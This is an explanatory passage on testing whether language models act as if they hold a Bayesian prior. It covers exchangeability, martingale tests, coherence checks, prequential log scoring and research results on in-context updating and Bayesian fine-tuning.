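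An ordinary classifier, such as one that estimates a patient's chance of recovery from age and test results, has one fixed set of weights after training. If it gives one patient a 71% chance, it will give the next patient with the same age and results 71% too, no matter how many such patients have failed to recover in the meantime. It behaves like the doctor who was certain of 0.71. One could call this a prior with all its probability at one point, but its DAC would always be infinite. Its forecasts change only if someone retrains it, and the training records must not include the test data.

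A language model has no built-in recovery rate, so the analyst has to supply the statistical model. The language model can output a different density for each prompt, and its training text may include the data. Whether it updates by Bayes' rule is an empirical question.

### A prior that nobody wrote down

A system can act as if it had a prior even if no one wrote one. The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of observations doesn't affect their joint probability. The doctor who was unsure whether the probability of recovery was 0.8 or 0.5 gave one recovery followed by two failures a probability of 0.0599, and would have given two failures followed by one recovery the same probability.

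The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor's probabilities are coherent and exchangeable for an unlimited sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, there is a distribution π over a number θ between 0 and 1 such that

$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta)$$

for every n, where k is the number of "yes" outcomes. The right side is the marginal likelihood for someone with prior π who treats the outcomes as independent given θ. The predictor's forecasts are therefore the same as that person's, and θ is the share of "yes" outcomes in the long run.

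The sequence has to be unlimited. Suppose someone draws two cards without replacement from a pack of one red and one black card. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but the cards can't both be red or both be black. No distribution over θ can produce this, because θ would have to be 0 to rule out two reds and 1 to rule out two blacks.

Forecasts for successive outcomes reveal the hidden prior. The unsure doctor gives the first patient a 71% chance of recovery and, if that patient recovers, gives the second 73.7%. Multiplying these gives a 0.523 probability that both recover, which equals the average of θ² by de Finetti's formula. Subtracting 0.71² leaves a variance of 0.019, so the prior has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The certain doctor gives 71% both times, so the variance is zero.

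### Checking order and expected forecasts

The theorem suggests two tests for a language model. One is to reorder the observations in its prompt and check whether its forecast changes. The forecast often does change, because the model's output depends on each token's position. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this a clear violation of exchangeability.

The other test adds imagined data. Before seeing any patients, the doctor forecasts a 71% chance of recovery. A recovery would raise the forecast for the next patient to 73.7%, and a failure would lower it to 64.5%. Weighting these by the doctor's own probabilities gives 0.71 × 0.737 + 0.29 × 0.645 = 0.71, the original forecast. Statisticians call this equality the *martingale property*. A model that started at 71% but moved to 80% after a recovery and 65% after a failure would have an expected forecast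 of 75.7%, so adding an imagined patient would raise its forecast on average.

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains that passing the order test isn't enough for exchangeability. A model could give the first patient a 50% chance of recovery and add one percentage point for each patient seen, whatever happened to them. Reordering the past patients wouldn't change its forecast, but the model would give a recovery followed by a failure a probability of 0.245 and the reverse order 0.255.

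If the martingale property holds, a researcher can find the prior by simulation. The researcher draws an outcome from the model's forecast, adds it to the prompt, asks for the next forecast, and repeats these steps many times. With the doctor's forecasts, the share of recoveries would settle near 0.8 in 70% of runs and near 0.5 in the rest. Starting from real data instead of an empty record gives what Fong and colleagues call a *martingale posterior*.

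### Results for language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *In-context learning* means predicting from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They imagine a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The model's average forecast for patient 51 should equal its average forecast for patient 100.

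In Falck and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, the models saw 50 outcomes and generated either 25 or 100 more. When they generated 25, most results were within the range expected from a Bayesian model with a flat prior, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. Results were worse for normally distributed numbers, where only GPT-3.5 avoided a clear violation. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a simple diagnostic task written in words. The researchers concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

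They also acknowledged that long sequences are a harsh test. If a model departs from Bayesian behaviour on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100, so they mostly used short sequences and removed outliers.

Later coin-flip experiments found something closer to Bayesian updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked small open models about a coin in 50 wordings. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without chat training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. As flips accumulated, the forecasts roughly followed Bayes' rule, except that recent flips counted more than older ones.

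Gupta and colleagues modelled this by multiplying the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ before adding each new flip. With a flat prior and γ = 0.9, heads followed by tails gives a forecast of 48.6% for heads, while tails followed by heads gives 51.4%. Ordinary updating gives 50% in either order. The discounted rule therefore isn't exchangeable, but it satisfies the martingale property exactly. In a long simulation, its forecast eventually settles at 0 or 1, so a model can pass the martingale test while implying an absurd prior in which each coin always lands on the same side.

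*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips of a biased coin. The smaller models often moved too little from 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The paper judged both against a flat prior, so some of the error could reflect a different prior rather than faulty updating. After 25 heads in 100 flips, for example, a flat prior gives a 25.5% chance of heads on the next flip, but a Beta(50, 50) prior gives 37.5%. A different prior can't explain why the smaller models sometimes gave visibly different forecasts depending on whether the flips arrived one at a time in a conversation or all in one prompt.

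In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with each answer added to the prompt. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the prompt with five answers drawn separately removed most of the drift. They point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

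Even a proof that a model satisfies the martingale property would reveal little about any prior it has over facts in the world, because the model's own answers aren't evidence about the question. A program that repeated one of its earlier answers at random would satisfy the property, whatever those answers were.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to reasoning. It measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the change in that belief after the model reasons or reads evidence. For a Bayesian, the slope of the change on the initial belief should be zero. If beliefs that start at 0.8 end at 0.85 on average, and those that start at 0.2 end at 0.15, the slope is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A positive slope indicates that the model tends to entrench whatever it believed at the start.

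### Whether approximate agreement is enough

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference but argue that the useful question is how much they worsen a model's forecasts. They measure this by how much worse the model's log score is than a Bayesian forecaster's. If the Bayesian forecast is 60%, and a model gives 70% with one ordering of the data and 50% with another, its score is worse by about 0.03 bits on average (using base-2 logarithms). Averaging the two forecasts gives 60%, which removes the difference.

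After 256 yes-or-no outcomes, the extra loss per forecast was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. These are roughly the extra losses from forecasting heads at 58% and 56%, respectively, instead of 50% for an even coin. To avoid infinite scores, 1% of each forecast was spread evenly over the answers. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the observed frequencies, especially when there were few observations. After a single head, for example, the observed frequency of heads is 100%.

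This is a good argument about forecasting, but it doesn't identify a prior. After 128 heads in 256 flips, a flat prior gives a 50% chance of heads on the next flip, and a Beta(8, 2) prior gives 51%. The models' typical errors were larger than that difference, which means many priors would fit about equally well.

Prior-data fitted networks raise the same issue in a milder form. TabPFN, a widely used one for tabular data, ignores row order by design, but Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, found signs of small departures from the martingale property and from a weaker condition. They argue that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for useful estimates of uncertainty. In their tests, simulating future data with TabPFN produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

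Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, rely less on the network's own updates. They keep only its first prediction and generate the later ones with a formula that satisfies the martingale property by construction. This guarantees that an implicit prior exists, but they note that this prior depends on both the network and the formula. Testing it against data would therefore test the two together.

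So even in the most favourable case, there are two priors that could be tested. A statistician can directly test the prior in the developer's simulator, and the trained network's behaviour implies a prior that is close to it but not necessarily identical.

### Comparing stated priors with behaviour

A language model's stated prior should match the one its predictions imply. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, tested whether it does for linear regressions on five medical datasets. They got the stated prior by asking GPT-3.5 for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient under 100 rewordings of the task, then combining the answers into a mixture of 100 normal distributions.

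To get the implied prior, they told the model to act as a linear model and gave it 25 made-up patients at a time, with no real outcomes. They fitted a regression to its predictions, which gave one set of coefficients. Repeating this five times for each of the 100 descriptions produced a distribution. They then compared the two priors with the *energy statistic*, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1:

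| Dataset | Stated against implied prior |
|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |

On every dataset, the model's stated prior differed from the prior implied by its predictions. Capstick and colleagues suggest that the stated prior may misrepresent what the model has learned, or that the model may fail to use what it has learned when it makes predictions. They favour the second explanation, because the implied coefficients were often centred near zero, as if the model had learned little about the diseases.

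If the model's answers vary at random from one request to the next, the coefficients this method fits vary too. This makes the implied prior look wider than it should, so part of the gap may be noise.

They also tested updating by showing the model 25 real cases, extracting its coefficients again, and comparing them with the result of applying Bayes' rule to the implied prior. The two roughly agreed for diabetes but not for heart disease. On the breast cancer and hypothyroidism data, the model's predictions were no longer linear once it had seen real cases, so the comparison wasn't reliable. The infection data were private, so the researchers couldn't show them to the model. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model might do better at both tasks.

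### Iterated in-context learning

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used a method from psychology that never asks for a prior. To find GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, they:

1. told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live
2. drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan
3. gave the model the new age in a fresh prompt and asked again
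4. repeated this for 12 rounds, in 100 separate chains, and took the final predictions as samples from the prior.

The recovery example shows why this can work. If we start with a rate of 0.8, simulate one patient at that rate, and have the doctor draw a new rate from the posterior, the new rate is 0.8 with probability 0.728. If we start with 0.5 instead, the new rate is 0.8 with probability 0.636. After many rounds, whichever rate we started with, the chain spends 0.636/(0.636 + 0.272) = 70% of its time at 0.8, which is the doctor's prior probability for that rate.

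The proof requires the model to have the same prior in every round, to assume the likelihood used to simulate the data, and to draw its answer at random from its posterior. The last condition is doubtful for a chat-trained model, which may just give its best guess. If the doctor always named the more probable rate after seeing two patients per round, the chain would spend 95% of its time at 0.8 instead of 70%.

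For coin flips, GPT-4's chains drifted towards 0 and 1, similar to what psychologists have found with people. Each round, the model saw ten flips and reported a new probability of heads. A model that only repeated the share of heads it saw would drift in the same way, because once all ten flips came up heads, it would report 100% and stay there. The drift could therefore reflect either a belief that coins tend to be heavily biased or mere copying of frequencies.

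Zhu and Griffiths provide better evidence for judgments about causes. They used the priors from the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions about whether a protein affects a gene. When the protein might promote the gene, the typical error was 0.19 with the chains' prior and 0.21 with a flat prior. When it might suppress the gene, the chains' prior had a slightly larger error (0.27 against 0.26) but a higher correlation with the answers (0.79 against 0.72). Predicting separate answers is the right kind of test, but the advantage was small. Zhu and Griffiths also ran chains for questions such as when people will establish a colony on Mars, where there are no data to check the result.

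### Coherence

De Finetti's theorem applies only to coherent probabilities, meaning ones that obey the axioms of probability. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and, when asked separately, 0.6 to its negation. One statement must be true and the other false, so the two Brier scores total 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Giving 0.5 to both would total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The second pair scores better whether or not the event happens, so no evidence about the event could justify the first.

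The same holds for any two reports a and b that don't sum to 1. Adding or subtracting the same amount from each to make them sum to 1 lowers the total score by

$$\frac{(a+b-1)^2}{2}$$

whether or not the event happens. With two reports of 0.6, this is 0.2²/2 = 0.02.

Li and colleagues' September 2026 study, which found Qwen3.8-27B inconsistent, also tested Jev on the same 160 three-label items. Jev is a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a label and the label's negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about half as much as for Qwen's stated probabilities and far less than for Qwen's token probabilities (0.293). By the formula above, the guaranteed loss averages at least 0.002 for Jev and at least 0.043 for Qwen's token probabilities.

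A model that always answers near 0 or 1 could look coherent just because it has little room to be inconsistent. To check for this, Li and colleagues also compared pairs where both models gave a label similar probabilities. The gap in coherence between Jev and Qwen's token probabilities was just as large (0.028 against 0.257).

Jev still wasn't coherent. Its average error was about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. When asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Asking which of the three applied changed its probabilities by an average of 0.09 per label. The study used one wording for each type of question, so some of the inconsistency may come from a general sensitivity to wording. Other models may do better. Li and colleagues cite work in which GPT-5's probabilities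 for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1.

Coherence is a weak requirement, since a model that gives an event 0.9 and its negation 0.1 is coherent even if the event almost never happens. Coherence on a single occasion also doesn't establish exchangeability, which concerns forecasts for a whole sequence. But if a model's probabilities are incoherent, an analyst has to decide which of them to use before looking for a prior that could have produced them.

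### No prior, several priors or a missed one

If a stated prior doesn't match a model's predictions, the model may have no prior, it may have several that depend on the prompt, or it may have one that the elicitation failed to capture. Forecasts after different sets of data can help to separate these cases. Suppose a model states Beta(40, 10) for a recovery rate. An evaluator shows it some patients and asks for the probability that the next one recovers. Two priors with the same mean imply quite different answers:

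| Patients shown | Forecast under Beta(40, 10) | Forecast under Beta(8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 12 of 20 recovered | 74% | 67% |
| 5 of 20 recovered | 64% | 43% |

If the model answers about 80%, 67% and 43%, and keeps giving those answers when the evaluator reorders the patients and rewords the prompt, then it acts as if its prior were Beta(8, 2). In that case the stated prior was too confident, and a better elicitation method should produce one closer to Beta(8, 2). The evaluator should fit the implied prior on some sets of patients and check it on others, because a flexible enough distribution can fit a few forecasts by chance.

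If the answers fit Beta(8, 2) under one wording and Beta(40, 10) under an equivalent one, the model has more than one prior. Checking a prior against data then tests the model and prompt together. An analyst can combine the priors, as *AutoElicit* does with its 100 descriptions, but the result depends on which wordings the analyst chose.

Even under a single wording, there may be no distribution that fits the forecasts. They might depend on the order of the patients, or drift as the model generates more of them. These effects are evidence against a prior only if they exceed the variation from repeating the identical prompt. The evaluator should also use short sequences, because long ones make priors hard to tell apart. After 1,200 recoveries in 2,000 patients, the two priors in the table give 60.5% and 60.1%, and hardly any model is consistent enough for its forecasts to show which one it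 is using.

For simple tasks such as coin flips, the evidence so far suggests that language models have several approximate priors. Their updating is often roughly Bayesian, but the starting point and the weight on new data vary with the wording and format. There is much less evidence for realistic tasks, and GPT-3.5's results on heart disease suggest that there may be no usable prior. The order and martingale studies used language models that are now several generations old, so results for current models could be different.

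These tests also need a sequence of similar observations. Patients in a trial come close to that, but the Bank of Korea's decision in July 2026 was a single event with its own circumstances. A model can give a sensible probability for such an event even without an exchangeable sequence from which to infer a prior.

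## Scoring successive predictions when no prior is stated

An evaluator can score a system's forecasts one after another without determining whether they come from a prior. The statistician Philip Dawid built a general approach to statistics on this idea and named it *prequential*, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984).

Dawid's principle is that the verdict on a forecaster should depend only on the outcomes and the numbers the forecaster gave, not on the method behind them. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) repeats one of his examples, a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 rain forecasts between 1972 and 1976. The stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained, and nobody needs to know how the forecaster arrived at them to see that they were good. According to *Anytime valid and asymptotically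 optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023), the principle also excludes outcomes that might have occurred but didn't. Prior predictive p-values, by contrast, depend on such outcomes. Dawid himself calls the principle "rather vague" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), but it translates into a definite procedure for a language model:

1. Describe the situation and ask for the probability of the next outcome.
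2. Reveal the outcome and record the log score of the model's forecast.
3. Add the outcome to the prompt and ask about the next one.
4. At the end of the sequence, add up the log scores.

The model predicts each outcome exactly once, without seeing later ones. Its training data also must not reveal the outcomes.

### Why the total equals the marginal likelihood

Suppose the forecaster is Bayesian, and let m(y₁, …, yᵢ) be the probability of the first i outcomes averaged over its prior. By the definition of conditional probability, its forecast for outcome i, given the earlier ones, is

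$$p_i=\frac{m(y_1,\ldots,y_i)}{m(y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})}$$

For the first outcome the denominator is 1. When we multiply the forecasts together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only the last numerator remains. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln p_i=-\ln m(y_1,\ldots,y_n)$$

The total log score is therefore the negative log marginal likelihood. The difference between two Bayesian forecasters' totals is the log Bayes factor between their priors, and the evaluator can compute this difference without seeing either prior.

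A uniform prior over a success rate gives a simple check. After k successes in n trials, it gives the next success a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 1, the probabilities of what happened are 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5. Their product is 0.05, and the log scores add up to 2.996, which is −ln 0.05. The direct calculation averages the likelihood over the prior:

$$\int_0^1\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac14-\frac15=0.05$$

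In the order 1, 0, 1, 1, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and the product is again 0.05.

With other scores, the total can depend on the order of the data. The same forecasts have a total Brier score of 1.08 in the first order and 1.10 in the second. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that within a broad class of scores only the log score gives a Bayesian the same total in every order.

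### When the order changes the total

A learned system may well get different totals when the same outcomes come in a different order. One example is the rule from the previous section that describes how some language models update, which multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9 before adding each new coin flip. This rule gives the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.0457, the outcomes 1, 0, 1, 1 a probability of 0.0476, and the outcomes 0, 1, 1, 1 a probability of 0.0521.

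If such differences are too large to be random variation between calls, the total isn't a marginal likelihood for any prior over a fixed success rate. It is still a valid score for the forecasts the system made, but it depends partly on the order, which is arbitrary and which the evaluator could pick to make a system look better or worse.

Averaging the totals over many random orders removes the need to choose one. The evaluator can also show the model the same earlier outcomes in several orders, average its forecasts for the next one, and score that average. This second method tests a different system, because it calls the model several times per forecast. Its score can't be worse than the average score of the separate forecasts, and Chlon and colleagues prove that the gap between the two equals the score a user loses by relying on one arbitrary order.

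Order can matter a great deal in practice. *Order Matters* (2025) sampled 128 orders of the examples in a prompt and found that order sometimes affected accuracy as much as the choice of examples did. But in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), a model trained specifically for Bayesian prediction gave almost the same forecasts across ten reorderings, even though nothing in its design guaranteed this.

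Reordering makes sense only if the order carries no information, as with patients in a trial. It doesn't make sense for a central bank's rate decisions, because each one depends on the last.

### Scores by position

A forecaster's first prediction reflects only what it brought to the task, while later predictions also reflect what it learned from the outcomes. A plot of the average log score against position in the sequence shows both. Suppose patients actually recover 80% of the time. These are the expected log scores of four forecasters for the first patient and for the sixth, after they have seen five outcomes:

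| Forecaster | First patient | Sixth patient |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.693 | 0.555 |
| Doctor unsure between 80% and 50% | 0.522 | 0.516 |
| Doctor certain of 71% | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Beta(1, 4) prior, which expects 20% | 1.332 | 0.711 |

The best possible score is 0.500. The two doctors start with the same score because both forecast 71%, but only the unsure one improves. The last forecaster starts with a very poor prior but learns quickly. Its total over a short sequence would be bad, and only the scores by position would show that this was mostly due to its early predictions.

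Each sequence has only one first outcome, so estimating the score at that position takes many separate sequences, such as the records of many hospitals.

An evaluator who cares mainly about how a system learns can leave the earliest predictions out of the score. Fong and Holmes suggest setting aside, for example, the first 10% or 50% of the data as preparation. In their simulation, 100 observations lay around a straight line, and they compared a straight-line model with a constant-only model. With a very wide prior on the slope, the total log score wrongly favoured the constant, by 158.8 to 160.8 (lower is better). When they used 10% of the data as preparation, averaged over random splits and rescaled the scores to the full sample, the score favoured the line, by 150.9 to 153.8. They recommend comparing models on the later scores only, but also reporting the early ones as an evaluation of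 the prior.

### A reference learner and a fair bet

A total log score means little unless it is compared with another forecaster's total on the same outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the uniform-prior rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is a good minimum standard because it assumes no prior knowledge and updates sensibly as outcomes are observed. Forecasting the observed frequency is a poor standard because it assigns failure a probability of zero after two successes, so the failure that comes next in the worked sequence makes its total infinite.

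The comparison has a natural interpretation as a bet. Suppose the reference learner sells contracts that pay $1 if an outcome occurs, at prices equal to its own probabilities. The unsure doctor starts with $1 and always divides all the money between the two outcomes in proportion to the doctor's own forecast. For the first patient, the doctor spends 71 cents on recovery at 50 cents a contract, which pays $1.42 if the patient recovers. With 1 standing for a recovery, the worked sequence goes like this:

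| Outcome | Doctor's probability for it | Reference learner's | Doctor's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.500 | $1.42 |
| 1 | 0.737 | 0.667 | $1.57 |
| 0 | 0.243 | 0.250 | $1.53 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.600 | $1.81 |

The final $1.81 is the likelihood ratio, 0.0904/0.05. The bet is fair in the sense that if the reference learner's probabilities are right, the doctor's money stays at $1 on average, whatever the doctor believes. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the reference learner, but winnings of 81 cents after four patients are very weak evidence. By Ville's inequality, if the reference learner is right, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the evaluator watches the running total and stops at the most favourable moment, which an ordinary p-value doesn't allow.

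*Prequential probability* (2009) describes the theory behind this scoring. In that theory, if a bettor grows infinitely rich by betting against a forecaster, the forecasts and outcomes disagree.

### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models learn from successive evidence, using a flight-booking task simple enough for exact Bayesian updating. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, with 624 possible sets of preferences. In each of five rounds, the language model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without feedback.

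The comparison program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal probabilities on all 624 possibilities and applies Bayes' rule. It picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most language models barely improved: Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. People in the assistant's role went from 39% to 47%.

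Qiu and colleagues then trained three small open models in two ways. One copy of each learned from dialogues in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The other imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its many wrong guesses in the early rounds. These are the percentages of correct recommendations:

| Model and training | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels, final round | Web shopping, final round |
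|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Trained on right answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Trained on right answers | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Trained on right answers | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
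| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The models learned more from the Bayesian's guesses than from the right answers. The researchers had expected this because they thought imitating the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain while evidence was limited. Although the models had trained only on flights, the training also transferred to hotels and to shopping for real products. The transfer to shopping is more impressive because the hotel task has the same structure as the flight task.

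The researchers also recruited 500 people to act as users. The original models did well after one round with these users but didn't improve in later rounds. Most people want cheap flights, so a model that starts with that assumption does well without learning anything about the individual. Measuring accuracy after only one round would not have shown that the models failed to improve.

Accuracy does not measure the probabilities behind a recommendation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined those probabilities in the same trained models. The Gemma copy trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on right answers. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the Assistant's (0.61 against 0.30).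 Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy's agreement with the Assistant. These results are encouraging for small models on a narrow task, but Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger models or ones that reason in words would benefit.

### Whether updates have the right size

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on real biology. Each case has a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain line of cancer cells, and up to 16 related experimental results. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the hypothesis was true, first with no results shown and then after each added result. Half the hypotheses were true. When the researchers scored each case once, at a single amount of evidence, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked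 the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores weren't significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

To judge the updates separately from the starting point, Igoe and colleagues compared cases with similar starting probabilities. If a model multiplies its odds on some hypotheses by ten after seeing a result, those hypotheses should have about ten times the odds of being true as hypotheses whose odds it hardly changed. They summarised this relationship as a slope, which is 1 for correctly sized updates and below 1 for overreaction. Every model's slope was below 1. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, which means that when it moves from 50% to 91%, the evidence justifies moving only to about 57%.

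Training on the Brier score raised Qwen's slope to 0.89. A second version, which output a probability directly instead of writing it, had the best Brier score (0.177) but a slope of only 0.41. A system can therefore forecast well overall and still misjudge individual pieces of evidence.

The models in the flight task learned too little from each round, while these models reacted too strongly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that the same model can err in either direction, depending on the form of the evidence. They showed nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 64 coin flips, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. Then they added new flips, usually 16, and measured how far the models' estimates moved. From this they calculated how much weight each model gave the old evidence, measured in flips. A Bayesian with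 a uniform prior would give 64 flips a weight of 64 in either form. The nine models gave them a weight of 20 to 53 as a list and 9 to 151 as a count, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

These differences have large effects on the forecast. Suppose 48 of the 64 flips were heads, and then 4 of 16 new flips are heads. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would lower the forecast for heads from 74% to 65%. The new forecast would be about 44% if the earlier flips counted as only 9 flips, and about 70% if they counted as 151.

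When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they weighted the 64 flips as if there were 58 to 67, in either form. An evaluator who scores successive predictions should therefore present past outcomes the same way in every prompt, and probably let the model reason before it answers.

### Bad priors and bad updating

In general, no sequence of forecasts can separate a bad prior from bad updating. Suppose one forecaster has a Beta(40, 10) prior and updates correctly. Another has a Beta(8, 2) prior but counts each patient as only a fifth of a patient. After k recoveries in n patients, their forecasts are

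$$\frac{40+k}{50+n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8+k/5}{10+n/5}$$

which are always equal. If both learn too slowly, the first has too confident a prior and the second gives new evidence too little weight, but they get the same score on every possible dataset. The slope that Igoe and colleagues measured has the same limitation, since it shows that updates are too large without showing why.

Forecasts that depend on the order of the outcomes seem to be clearer evidence of bad updating, but only if the success rate is fixed. If the rate drifts over time, a correct Bayesian should give recent outcomes more weight.

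A good total score doesn't establish that the forecasts come from one coherent distribution, because the evaluator sees only the forecasts the system made after the outcomes that occurred, not the ones it would have made after other outcomes. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that good calibration in a sequence doesn't establish a single coherent distribution either.

Beliefs about parameters affect the score only through the forecasts they imply. Suppose patients recover only if they take a drug and respond to it. One doctor is certain that 90% take it and 80% of those respond, and another is certain that 80% take it and 90% of those respond. Both forecast a 72% chance of recovery for each patient, so no number of recorded recoveries can show which doctor is right. Someone would also have to record which patients took the drug and ask the doctors to forecast that.
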